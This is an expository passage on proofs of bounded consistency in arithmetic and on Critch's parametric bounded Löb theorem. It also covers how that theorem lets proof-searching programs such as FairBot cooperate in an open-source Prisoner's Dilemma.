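Hrubeš constructed φ specifically for this purpose. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, found an example that does not depend on a self-referential sentence of this kind. They used the slow consistency of PA, written Con*(PA), which is the statement that

for every x, if F_ε0(x) is defined, then IΣ_x is consistent.

F_ε0(x) is defined for every number x, so Con*(PA) is true if and only if PA is consistent. But PA cannot prove that F_ε0 is total, and in some nonstandard models F_ε0(x) is undefined from some nonstandard x onwards. In those models, slow consistency covers only the fragments below that point. PA does not prove Con*(PA), and PA + Con*(PA) does not prove Con_PA.

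Freund and Pakhomov showed that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of PA + Con*(PA). They first prove in IΣ_1 that, for every x, if F_ε0(x) is defined, then PA + Con*(PA) has no proof of a contradiction with at most x symbols. To prove this, they turn a supposed proof of a contradiction into an infinite proof tree, remove the complicated cuts, and follow a path of false statements through the tree. F_ε0(x) is large enough to bound the numbers that matter along this path. The path cannot end, because it would have to end at an axiom, and the axioms are true. It cannot go on forever, because the ordinals attached to the tree would then decrease forever.

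It remains for PA to prove that F_ε0(n) is defined for a given n. Computing the value would take far too long. Instead, PA can use Gentzen's method for proving induction along ordinals up to a tower of ω's. Given a property R of ordinals, let J(γ) be the claim that

for every β, if R holds of everything below β, then R holds of everything below β + ω^γ.

This is similar to Solovay's shortcut, with β + ω^γ in place of z + x. Induction for J up to an ordinal α gives induction for R up to ω^α, so nesting the construction about n times gives a tower of height n. As with truth definitions, R must appear only once at each level to keep the formula short. The resulting proof has polynomial length but uses increasingly complicated induction axioms. In IΣ_n, which lacks those axioms, any proof that F_ε0(n) is defined is extremely long.

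Since PA + Con*(PA) does not prove Con_PA, this result does not refute CON^N+ either, but it comes close. One can keep adding slow consistency statements to PA through infinitely many stages, numbered by ordinals, and the theory at stage ε0 is equivalent to PA + Con_PA. Freund and Pakhomov also proved their result for a slow version of reflection, which implies every stage before ε0, so PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for each of those stages. Whether it also has them for stage ε0 is open.

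PA with slow reflection also proves the totality of a function that eventually outgrows every function PA alone proves total. So the bounded consistency of an extension can be easy to prove even if the extension proves the totality of much faster-growing functions.

The same method cannot give polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency sentences for PA + Con_PA, though this leaves open whether another method could. If PA proved the first part of the argument with Con_PA in place of Con*(PA), it would also prove that PA proves every bounded consistency sentence for PA + Con_PA. Then PA + Con_PA would prove its own consistency, by the reflection argument above.

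### Which extensions are easy?

*Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for S to have polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of S + φ. Suppose S has polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency, and S^1_2 proves that if S is consistent, so is S + φ. Then any proof of a contradiction in S + φ yields one in S that, by Parikh's theorem, is at most polynomially longer. S can therefore derive the bounded consistency of S + φ from its own bounded consistency, taken with an at most polynomially larger limit on proof length.

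Monroe had conjectured that S has such short proofs exactly if IΔ0+exp proves the implication from Con_S to the consistency of S + φ. Hrubeš's theorem gives a counterexample. The first step of its proof uses the fact that T does not prove φ. S can prove that T has no proof of φ up to any given length, but cannot prove this in general. It is still open whether a proof of the implication in IΔ0+exp is enough for short proofs, because Parikh's bound fails once exponentiation is total.

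Monroe found a standard form for hard extensions. The Busy Beaver number for k is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with k states takes. Let W_k be S^1_2 with exponentiation and an axiom giving the exact value of this number. If S lacks polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of S + φ for some true φ, then it also lacks polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of W_k whenever k is sufficiently large.

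The chain lemma explains why. Some Turing machine searches for a contradiction in S + φ. If k is at least the number of its states, W_k can prove that the machine never halts by running it for the number of steps in the axiom, and so proves that S + φ is consistent. If S had short proofs of the bounded consistency of W_k, it would therefore have them for S + φ too. This provides specific candidates for a hard extension, but doesn't make it easier to prove that one exists.

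A theory's bounded consistency may also be hard to prove without any increase in strength. If CON^N holds, the theory S′ described earlier, which has infinitely many axioms but proves the same sentences as S, lacks polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency. Hrubeš's theorem and Monroe's sufficient condition both rely on a theory having short proofs of its own bounded consistency, so they do not cover extensions of S′.

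*Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) shows that hard theories exist if we require only that a program can list a theory's axioms, not that it can tell whether a given sentence is an axiom. For every sound theory S that meets this weaker requirement, there is another, T, such that no computable function of n bounds the length of S-proofs of Con_T(n). This does not prove CON^N, because there may be no algorithm that recognizes T's axioms, even when a polynomial-time algorithm recognizes those of S.

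### Relations among the conjectures

Pudlák showed that the finite reflection conjecture RFN_1 follows from CON. He showed that it also follows from SAT, a similar conjecture which says that there is no p-optimal proof system for satisfiable formulas. Satisfying assignments are short proofs of satisfiability, but there may be no efficient way to turn other proofs into assignments. Khaniki (2019), in *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain*, proved conversely that if RFN_1 holds, then so does at least one of CON and SAT.

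To see why, suppose both kinds of p-optimal system exist, and T proves "for every v there is a u such that ψ(v, u)", where u and v have limited length. Substituting values for v turns this proof into a T-proof of each instance. We can write the claim that this substitution always works as a tautology, and the p-optimal system for tautologies proves it. The p-optimal system for satisfiable formulas then justifies the step from "T proves that a suitable u exists" to "a suitable u exists". A theory that proves both systems sound can combine these steps, so one can construct its proofs of RFN_T(n) in polynomial time, which makes RFN_1 false.

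Khaniki also constructed two oracles that separate CON from the conjecture about search problems that always have a solution. Relative to the first, tautologies have a p-optimal proof system, but there is no such search problem to which all the others reduce. Relative to the second, tautologies have no optimal proof system, but a polynomial-time algorithm solves every such search problem. The algorithm guesses a solution by assuming that the oracle contains only the strings it has found so far. Each wrong guess reveals another string in the oracle. Khaniki chose incompressible strings, and a long run of wrong guesses would give a way to compress them, so the algorithm soon finds a solution.

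Any proof that one of these two conjectures implies the other would therefore need an argument that fails for some oracles. In the 2026 version of *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain*, Titus Dose gives an oracle relative to which SAT is false but no disjoint pair of NP sets is universal, a condition stronger than CON^N. An earlier oracle of Dose's makes P ≠ NP true and RFN_1 false. Pudlák had hoped to find one general conjecture that implies all the others, but these oracles suggest that none of the current ones does.

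A later theorem of Khaniki's, described by Monroe, concerns CON^N+ more directly. It shows that a recursive jump operator exists if and only if a weakened form of the conjecture holds. The weakened form says that S lacks polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of S + Con_S whenever S is consistent, has finitely many axioms and contains a certain sound base theory. Relative to Egidy's 2026 oracle, neither optimal proof systems nor recursive jump operators exist. If Khaniki's equivalence also holds relative to that oracle, then CON^N is true there but CON^N+ is false. Even a proof of CON^N might then not show that adding Con_S to S is enough to make bounded consistency hard for S to prove.

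## Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem

Friedman's bound is a version of Gödel's second theorem for proofs of limited length. Almost forty years later, Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a corresponding version of Löb's theorem. He wanted to know what programs do when they search for proofs about their own behaviour.

### Why a bounded search seems to fall short

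Let R_k be a program that searches all strings of at most k symbols for a T-proof that R_k outputs 1. It outputs 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. Which does it output?

Both answers look consistent. If there is such a proof, R_k finds it and outputs 1, as proved. If there is none, R_k outputs 0. Without the limit k, Löb's theorem would determine the output. Let A be the sentence "the program outputs 1". From the program's definition, T would prove that if A has a proof, then A is true, so by Löb's theorem T would prove A. But a search without a limit might never end, so a program that always gives an answer must limit its search. T can then prove only □_k A → A, whereas Löb's theorem requires □A → A.

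Critch raised this doubt himself in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, about a program that searches for proofs of up to 10^100 symbols. He wondered whether the strange consequences of Löb's theorem come from assuming infinite resources. Only an infinite set can be the same size as a proper part of itself, and perhaps, similarly, only an infinite reasoner can model itself completely.

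The doubt is reasonable because T proves □_n A → A for every fixed n, even if A is false. The hypothesis is therefore informative only if its own proof is short.

### Two limits on length

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, had already seen this. Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, sketched an argument that a program much like R_k outputs 1. A later draft, *loebian cooperation version 2*, states a bounded Löb theorem with two separate limits. For every theory T that includes PA, there is a computable function L such that, for any sentence S and number N,

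if T proves □_{L(N)} S → S in at most N symbols, then T proves S.

The draft omits the proof, but the theorem follows from Friedman's argument. Suppose T proves □_L S → S in N symbols, and let T′ be T together with ¬S. Ignoring small terms, T′ proves in N symbols that S has no T-proof of at most L symbols. A few more steps turn a contradiction in T′ into a T-proof of S, so T′ has proved its own consistency up to about L symbols. If L is larger than E(N), where E is the expansion function, Friedman's argument shows that a proof this short exists only if T′ has a contradiction of about L symbols. T therefore proves S. If E(N) = N² and T proves the implication in a million symbols, L has to be a little over 10^12.

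Swapping the two limits makes the theorem false, because if L is small and N may be large, the exhaustive check proves the implication for every sentence S. The draft's author commented that finding a working formulation is "surprisingly tricky". Another commenter pointed out that the lengths depend on how efficient T's notation is, so the theorem needs explicit assumptions about the proof system.

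In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people had told him they expected the bounded version of Löb's theorem to hold, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. Pudlák's work and the forum posts did not quite apply, because the sentences he cared about refer to the length limit, so "R_k outputs 1" is a different sentence for each k. He needed a theorem about a family of sentences, with a length limit that grows with k. He says most of his work went into getting around this difficulty.

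### The theorem

Critch (2016) assumes three things about the theory T:

- T can express every computable function.
- T can write the number k with about log k symbols.
- T allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.

Let p(k) be a formula with k as its only free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(O(log k)). The parametric bounded Löb theorem is:

If T proves ∀k (□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)), then there is a number k̂ such that T proves ∀k > k̂ p(k).

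Inside the box, p(k) stands for the sentence with the binary numeral for k in place of the variable. For k = 13, the hypothesis is that if p(13) has a proof of at most f(13) symbols, then p(13) holds. The logarithm is base 2, and O(log k) stands for an unspecified constant multiple of log k. The growth condition is that for every constant c, f(k) exceeds E(c·log k) once k is large enough.

The condition matches the two limits of the forum version. T has a single proof of the hypothesis for all k, so substituting a numeral for k gives a proof of each instance with about log k symbols. The length of this short proof corresponds to N. The limit on proofs of p(k) is f(k), which corresponds to L and must be larger than E(N).

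For R_k, p(k) is the statement "R_k outputs 1" and f(k) is k. The theorem's hypothesis follows from the program's code, and T can prove it. T therefore proves that R_k outputs 1 for every k > k̂. Substituting a numeral for k gives a proof for each particular k. The length of that proof in symbols is a constant plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k when k is large, so R_k finds this proof or another proof of the same sentence and outputs 1.

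MIRI announced the result as a generalization of Löb's theorem and therefore of Gödel's. If p(k) is a sentence A that does not depend on k, and T proves that f has no upper bound, then the hypothesis is equivalent to □A → A and the theorem reduces to Löb's. The new cases are those where p(k) changes with k.

Löb's theorem does not cover those cases directly. Let A be the sentence ∀k > k̂ p(k), and suppose it has a proof of n symbols. Then p(k) has a proof of n symbols plus a multiple of log k. That proof is within the limit f(k) only if k is large compared with n, so the hypothesis gives p(k) only for those k. To prove □A → A, T would need p(k) for every k above k̂, however long the supposed proof of A is.

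### A formula that refers to its own instances

Löb's proof uses a sentence B that is equivalent to □B → A. Critch replaces it with a formula B(k), using a version of the diagonal lemma with a parameter. For any formula F(x, k), there is a formula B(k) such that T proves

∀k (B(k) ↔ F(⌜B⌝, k)).

To construct B, let d(n) be the code of the formula we get by replacing the variable x in formula number n with the numeral for n. Let a be the code of F(d(x), k). Replacing x with the numeral for a gives F(d(a), k), which we take as B(k). By the definition of d, the code of B(k) is d(a), so B(k) is equivalent to F(⌜B⌝, k), and T can prove this by a calculation.

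With the parameter, T has one proof of fixed length for all k. Applying the ordinary lemma to each k separately would give infinitely many sentences and infinitely many proofs.

For F(x, k), take the formula "if formula number x, with the numeral for k inserted, has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The function g will be chosen below. T then proves

∀k (B(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} B(k) → p(k))).

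### Four rules for bounded provability

The proof uses four properties of □_n. Three are the derivability conditions with proof lengths attached, and the fourth covers the universal quantifier. Here c is a constant.

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □_n φ for some fixed n.
2. If T proves □_n ∀k φ(k) for a fixed n, then T proves that each instance φ(k) has a proof of at most c·log k symbols, for k ≥ 2.
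3. T proves □_a(φ → χ) → (□_b φ → □_{a+b+c} χ).
4. T proves □_a φ → □_{E(a)} □_a φ.

Property 2 needs efficient numerals. With textbook numerals, p(k) would have more than k symbols, so R_k could not write down the sentence it is trying to prove. Abbreviations keep the constant in property 3 independent of φ and χ. The theorem would probably still hold without them, because each formula in the proof has about log k symbols, so copying one out adds only another multiple of log k.

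### The proof

Let h(k) be E(g(k)), and let c now be a constant large enough for every step. Lines 1 to 6 are reasoning inside T.

1. The equivalence for B(k) is a theorem with a fixed proof. By properties 1 and 2, each instance of its left-to-right half, B(k) → (□_{g(k)} B(k) → p(k)), has a proof of at most c·log k symbols.
2. Suppose B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. By property 3, □_{g(k)} B(k) → p(k) then has a proof of at most g(k) + c·log k symbols.
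3. By property 4, □_{g(k)} B(k) has a proof of at most h(k) symbols.
4. Combining lines 2 and 3 by property 3 gives a proof of p(k) with at most g(k) + h(k) + c·log k symbols.
5. For all k above some number k_2, this is at most f(k). So □_{f(k)} p(k) holds, and the hypothesis of the theorem gives p(k).
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that □_{g(k)} B(k) → p(k) for all k > k_2. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so B(k) holds for all k > k_2.
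7. Line 6 is again a theorem with one fixed proof. By properties 1 and 2, T proves that for each k > k_2, B(k) has a proof of at most c·log k symbols.
8. If g grows faster than log k, this is at most g(k) for all k above some k̂. T therefore proves □_{g(k)} B(k) for all k > k̂.
9. Lines 6 and 8 give p(k) for all k > k̂.

The proof has the same structure as Löb's. Almost every step takes a multiple of log k symbols, because it only inserts a numeral into a theorem that T has already proved. The most demanding step is line 3, where T has to verify a proof of up to g(k) symbols. That proof is hypothetical, so T never verifies a real proof of that size, but f(k) must be large enough to allow for the verification.

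So g must grow faster than log k (for line 8), and g(k) + h(k) + c·log k must be at most f(k) (for line 5).

To see that such a g exists, let n be the largest number with E(n) ≤ f(k). By the growth condition on f, n grows faster than log k. Let g(k) be the geometric mean of log k and n, that is, the square root of their product, rounded down. It also grows faster than log k, and n grows faster than it does. For large k, then, c·log k is at most g(k), and 3·g(k) is at most n. E is an increasing function with whole-number values, so adding 1 to its input adds at least 1 to its output. Hence

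E(g(k)) + g(k) + c·log k ≤ E(g(k)) + 2·g(k) ≤ E(3·g(k)) ≤ E(n) ≤ f(k).

It also helps if g is easy to compute, because T has to verify the value of g(k) in line 3. When f(k) is k and E is a polynomial, a simple choice such as g(k) = (log k)² works.

For example, let k be 10^100, let f(k) = k, and let E be squaring. Then log k is about 332 and n is 10^50. Their geometric mean gives a g(k) of about 1.8 × 10^26, and h(k) is its square, about 3.3 × 10^52. Together, g(k) and h(k) use a negligible part of the 10^100 symbols available. Substituting into line 9 gives a proof of p(k) far shorter than any of these bounds, with a fixed number of symbols plus a few thousand for the numeral.

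### How fast the limit has to grow

The expansion function decides how small f can be. The table gives E(log k) for k = 10^100.

| Expansion function E(n) | E(log k) for k = 10^100 |
|---|---|
| n | 332 |
| n·log n | about 2,800 |
| n·(log n)² | about 23,000 |
| n² | about 110,000 |
| n³ | about 37 million |
| 2^n | 10^100 |

The actual limits differ from these, because f has to outgrow E(c·log k) for every constant c. For example, the binary numeral for 10^100 has 333 digits but takes about 2,000 symbols to write. Squaring 333 gives about 110,000, while squaring 2,000 gives four million.

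If the expansion function is quadratic, f has to grow faster than (log k)², so a limit of (log k)³ or k would be enough. If it were exponential, a limit of k would not be enough, since 2^(c·log k) is k^c. But the expansion function is at most polynomial even for very weak theories, so f(k) = k always grows fast enough.

Critch argues that E is linear for realistic theorem provers but does not prove it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) assume instead that there is a constant e* such that a proof of k symbols has a verification of at most e*·k symbols. They can then replace the growth condition with one that involves only log k. The lack of a proof matters less than it might seem, because any polynomial bound on E is enough for a program that searches k symbols. The assumption would matter for a program whose limit was, say, (log k)².

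The theorem cannot hold for a proof limit f(k) below log k. Suppose f(k) is half of log k, and a proof has to state its conclusion in full. The numeral for k alone has at least log k symbols, so no proof of p(k) fits within the limit. T can prove this, so it can prove that □_{f(k)} p(k) is false for every k, and therefore that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) holds. This works for every formula p, including "k ≠ k". If the theorem covered this f, T would prove k ≠ k for all large k and be inconsistent.

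The 2022 paper explains its growth condition as "f(k) exceeds some positive multiple of log k for all large k", which is too weak. Half of log k satisfies this condition, so the lemma is false if read literally. For large k, f(k) must exceed every positive multiple of log k, or at least a large enough one. The paper applies the lemma only to limits of k and k/2, so its results are not affected.

### T must be able to prove that f grows

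Line 5 has a less obvious gap. Because this line is part of a T-proof, T must prove that g(k) + h(k) + c·log k is at most f(k) for large k. The statement of the theorem requires only that f grow fast enough, which makes the inequality true but does not guarantee that T can prove it.

This goes wrong in the following example. Let p(k) be "k ≠ k". The function f searches for a T-proof of p(k) with at most k symbols, and f(k) is 0 if there is one and k if there is none. If T is consistent, the search never succeeds, so f(k) = k for every k, which grows quickly. But T also proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k, because p(k) has no proof of at most f(k) symbols whether or not the search succeeds. If it fails, it has ruled out such a proof, and if it succeeds, f(k) = 0 and no proof has 0 symbols. The theorem's hypothesis is therefore true, but its conclusion would make T inconsistent.

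The trick, as in Rosser's provability predicate, is to define a familiar function in such a strange way that T can't prove what the function does. Requiring T to prove the growth condition from some specific number onward fixes this. T can easily do so when the limit is written in an ordinary way, such as k or k/2, as it is in the cases people use.

This also helps with an objection to the theorem's usefulness. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepts that the theorem may be true but worries that the threshold k̂ might be a nonstandard number, because an agent that reasons in PA cannot tell whether it is working in a nonstandard model. The theorem would then not apply to any program that someone can run.

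In Critch's theorem, however, "there is a number k̂" is a claim about T, not a sentence inside T. We find k̂ by comparing the lengths of actual T-proofs with the values of g and f, so it is an ordinary number, and T proves ∀k > k̂ p(k) with the numeral for k̂ written out. That sentence therefore holds in every model of T. R_k searches through actual finite strings, one of which is the proof, so it does not work inside a model either. Stevens would be right if T proved only that some threshold exists, without proving it for any particular number, because a nonstandard model could then have only nonstandard thresholds. The proof avoids this problem when T can prove the growth condition from a specific number on.

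### Nobody has computed the threshold

Critch proves that k̂ exists but gives no value for it, so although k̂ is an ordinary number, it could still be far too large to be useful. Finding a value would require writing out line 6 in a particular formal system and counting its symbols. Friedman left the same kind of work undone for his bound.

A rough calculation shows how much k̂ depends on g. Suppose the fixed part of the proof in line 6 takes a million symbols (an invented figure), inserting a numeral takes six symbols for each binary digit, and E(n) = n². Take f(k) = k. If g(k) = √k/3, line 8 requires √k to be a little over three million, so k̂ is about 9 × 10^12. If g(k) = (log k)², line 8 requires log k to be a little over 1,000, so k̂ has about 300 decimal digits. Both choices of g are allowed and lead to the same theorem, but the values of k̂ differ by a factor of about 10^290. Each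 value is only an upper limit on where p(k) starts to hold.

To get a usable value, one should choose g as large as line 5 permits. The threshold then depends mainly on the length of the fixed proof and much less on the numerals. The estimate of E now matters, because it limits how large g can be. If E(n) were 100·n, g(k) could be k/200, and the same million symbols would give a threshold of about 200 million.

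### Later versions and open problems

Critch (2019) published the result in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. The abstract presents it as a theorem about formal verification software and theorem provers, and the references now include Pudlák's 1986 paper alongside the 1998 chapter. The theorem is substantially the same as in the preprint. E can be any increasing computable function, including one with linear growth.

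The restatement by Critch and colleagues requires f to be increasing and requires the hypothesis to hold only for k above some number k_1. The proof above never uses the fact that f is increasing. As Critch had already noted in the preprint, starting from k_1 changes little, because we can choose k_2 to be at least k_1.

The same 2022 paper asks whether Löb's theorem has a more transparent proof, one that does without the sentence B. The idea is to write a proof of C that refers to itself:

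1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C.
4. Therefore C.

Line 1 is hard to justify. A proof can contain a short description of its own text, much as a program can print its own source code. But justifying line 1 also requires showing that the text is a valid proof, which includes checking line 1 itself. Written out in full, this check would presumably be longer than the proof that has to contain it. A self-referring proof would therefore have to establish its own validity indirectly, and it is not clear that this would be simpler than B.

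It is also unclear how much of Löb's logic, the laws that PA proves about □, carries over to proofs of bounded length. Critch's theorem is about one hypothesis with one box. An argument with several nested boxes needs a length limit for each box, and every step makes the proofs longer. Barasz (2014) and five co-authors used the full logic to analyse idealized programs that search for proofs without a length limit. In 2021 they added a note saying that bounded analogues of their results had yet to be proved.

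Lawrence Paulson verified Gödel's second theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle in 2015, and Löb's theorem follows from the same formalization. Nobody seems to have formalized the bounded version as of 2026. It would be harder to formalize because it also needs an explicit limit on the length of the proofs in D3, which is already the hardest condition to formalize. But a formalization with explicit constants would give a value for E in one real system, and from it a value for k̂.

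## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Critch proved the parametric theorem to settle a question in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Critch uses these payoffs, with Player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
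| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players submit programs that read each other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. His example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and a player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea back to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

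This equilibrium is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code or translates it into another programming language, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

### FairBot

FairBot_k responds to what the opponent does rather than how its code is written. It searches for a T-proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It finds a proof for a program that always cooperates if k is large enough, and finds none for a program that always defects.

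Two copies of FairBot_k seem bound to defect, because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate and neither is instructed to cooperate first. A proof that the first copy finds a proof that the second copy finds a proof, and so on, would never fit into k symbols. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two copies would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it. About 95% expected both searches to end without a proof.

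Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate if k is large, for the same reason that R_k, the program that looks for a proof that it outputs 1, does output 1. If the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate. By the parametric theorem, such a proof exists for every k above some threshold. There is no regress because the proof never traces one program's search inside the other's.

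The pair is also a program equilibrium. An opponent that defects against FairBot_k gets 1, and no opponent gets more than 2.

Critch and colleagues also define a program with the opposite default, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same theorem, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large, even though their policy seems friendlier.

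### Programs with different code

Barasz and five co-authors showed in 2014 that FairBot cooperates with itself when proofs can have any length. The same argument works for two FairBots with different code. Let a be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and b the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. T proves □b → a and □a → b from the code of the two programs. A proof of a ∧ b gives proofs of both a and b, so T proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), and by Löb's theorem T proves a ∧ b. But these FairBots are not real programs, because no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof.

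With bounded searches, the proofs have to fit within the limits of both programs. Suppose A_m plays against B_n. The sentence "B_n cooperates with A_m" contains the number n. If n is larger than 2^m, its numeral alone has more than m digits, and A_m cannot even write the sentence down within m symbols. Critch therefore lets the limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. For an increasing function G, a program A_k is G-fair if T proves the following for any opponent whose source code has ℓ symbols:

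if "the opponent cooperates with A_k" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, then A_k cooperates.

The theorem requires a function f that grows faster than E(O(log k)), as in the parametric theorem, but more slowly than k, and that satisfies G(ℓ) > 6·f(2^ℓ). If these conditions hold, then for any two G-fair programs A_k and B_k there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate whenever m and n are both above r.

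The condition on G is milder than it looks, because f can be a power of log k. If E is linear, f(k) = (log k)² works, so f(2^ℓ) = ℓ² and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. An opponent with 1,000 symbols of code then raises the limit by seven million symbols. If E is quadratic, f(k) = (log k)³ works, and the same opponent raises the limit by seven billion.

The proof applies the parametric theorem to a statement about all large limits at once.

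1. Let p(k) be the sentence "for all m and n above k, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other". Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols.
2. Substituting numerals for m and n gives a proof that A_m cooperates with B_n. By Critch's estimate it has at most 4·f(k) + 2·log m + log n symbols, plus a constant.
3. B_n accepts proofs of up to n symbols plus G of the length of A_m's code. That code contains the number m, so it has more than log m symbols, and the condition on G makes this extra allowance larger than 6·f(m). If f is increasing, the allowance covers 4·f(k) + 2·log m when m is large, and n covers the rest.
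4. B_n therefore cooperates, and by the same reasoning so does A_m. Hence T proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all large k.
5. The parametric theorem gives p(k) for all k above some k̂.

### What "unexploitable" means

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. FairBot_k has this property for every k, even far below the threshold. It cooperates only after finding a proof in T that the opponent cooperates, and if T is sound, the opponent does. If the opponent always halts, T only needs to be consistent, because writing out the opponent's computation would give a proof in T of any actual defection.

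G-fairness requires a program to cooperate under certain conditions but never requires it to defect, so a program that always cooperates is G-fair. Critch's theorem therefore also covers programs that others can exploit.

Being unexploitable does not guarantee a good result. Two copies of FairBot_k with a small k both defect and get 1 each. FairBot_k can also exploit a cooperative opponent, since it defects if the opponent's code is too convoluted for a proof of cooperation to fit in k symbols. The definition assumes that the source code a program reads is the code its opponent runs, and the payoffs do not account for the computation used in the proof search.

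### The cost of searching

The proof search takes an enormous amount of computation if FairBot_k tries every string in turn, because the number of strings grows exponentially with k. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they cooperate in a fraction of a second. Trying a particular proof first works well against an opponent whose designer had the same proof in mind, but less well against an unfamiliar program. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots with heuristic proof search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and list this as an open problem.

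In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to verify the bounded Löb theorem and FairBot's cooperation with itself. Their system is PA with two extra constants for the actions. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code, and Lean checked every step. About 96,000 of those lines prove that a polynomial of degree 16 bounds the expansion function.

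That is enough for the theorem but gives no useful threshold. Ignoring constants, k overtakes (log k)^16 only at a little over 3 × 10^32, and a FairBot with that limit could never finish an exhaustive search. The true expansion function may be far smaller. Duclaux and colleagues did not compute any thresholds, and they proved what the programs would do without running the searches.

### Proving that a search fails

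Löb's theorem helps when a proof would make itself true. It is less help when one program must prove that another program's search finds nothing. Several of the ten open problems in Critch and colleagues' 2022 paper involve such cases, with these programs besides FairBot and CUPOD:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".
- DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".
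- PrudentBot, which comes from the work on unbounded proofs, cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. It can therefore take advantage of programs that always cooperate.

| Open problem | Result for Duclaux and colleagues' system |
|---|---|
| FairBot against CUPOD | FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, for every k |
| FairBot against DIMCID | both defect, for large k |
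| CUPOD against CIMCIC | three outcomes remain possible |
| Is there a bounded PrudentBot? | yes, but its cooperation with FairBot and with itself depends on an open question |

Critch and colleagues had conjectured the first result. FairBot and CUPOD are mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, but the proof checker might treat the letters C and D differently. Duclaux and colleagues prevent this by having the two action constants stand for 0 and 1 without axioms that specify which is which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. So FairBot finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates if and only if CUPOD finds a proof that FairBot defects. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

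The second result shows that the 2022 paper is wrong to claim that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID looks for a proof of "I defect or my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. Any proof that DIMCID defects directly yields a proof of this statement. By the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent when k is large.

The last two rows involve bounded consistency. To cooperate with FairBot_k, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot_k defects against a program that always defects, which means proving that FairBot_k's proof search fails. Barasz and co-authors let PrudentBot use PA + Con_PA for this step, because PA cannot prove in general that it has no proof of a falsehood. If both programs are limited to proofs of at most k symbols, PrudentBot needs a proof of about k symbols for Con_T(k), or for the same statement with a slightly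 different k. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If it does, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate, and if not, they both defect. Duclaux and colleagues analysed the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and nine of them depend on questions of this kind.

Pudlák's upper bound suggests a fix for PrudentBot. PA has proofs of Con_PA(k) whose length is polynomial in k, so a PrudentBot with that many symbols available for its second search should be able to show that FairBot_k's search fails.

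The 2022 list also includes a game with a third action that is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Another item on the list is the question of when a population containing FairBots evolves to reward cooperation that is easy to verify.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. Two programs that always simulate each other would never stop, so in 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against FairBot and copies the opponent's action.

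When the program plays against a copy of itself, each call has probability ε of ending the chain with "cooperate", and every earlier call then returns the same answer. The chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε calls, or 100 calls when ε = 1%. This method needs no proof search and has no unknown threshold.

The program is slightly exploitable, however, because a program that always defects benefits from the unconditional cooperation. Oesterheld uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. Always defecting then earns 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε on average, which is no more than 3 if ε is at most 2/3.

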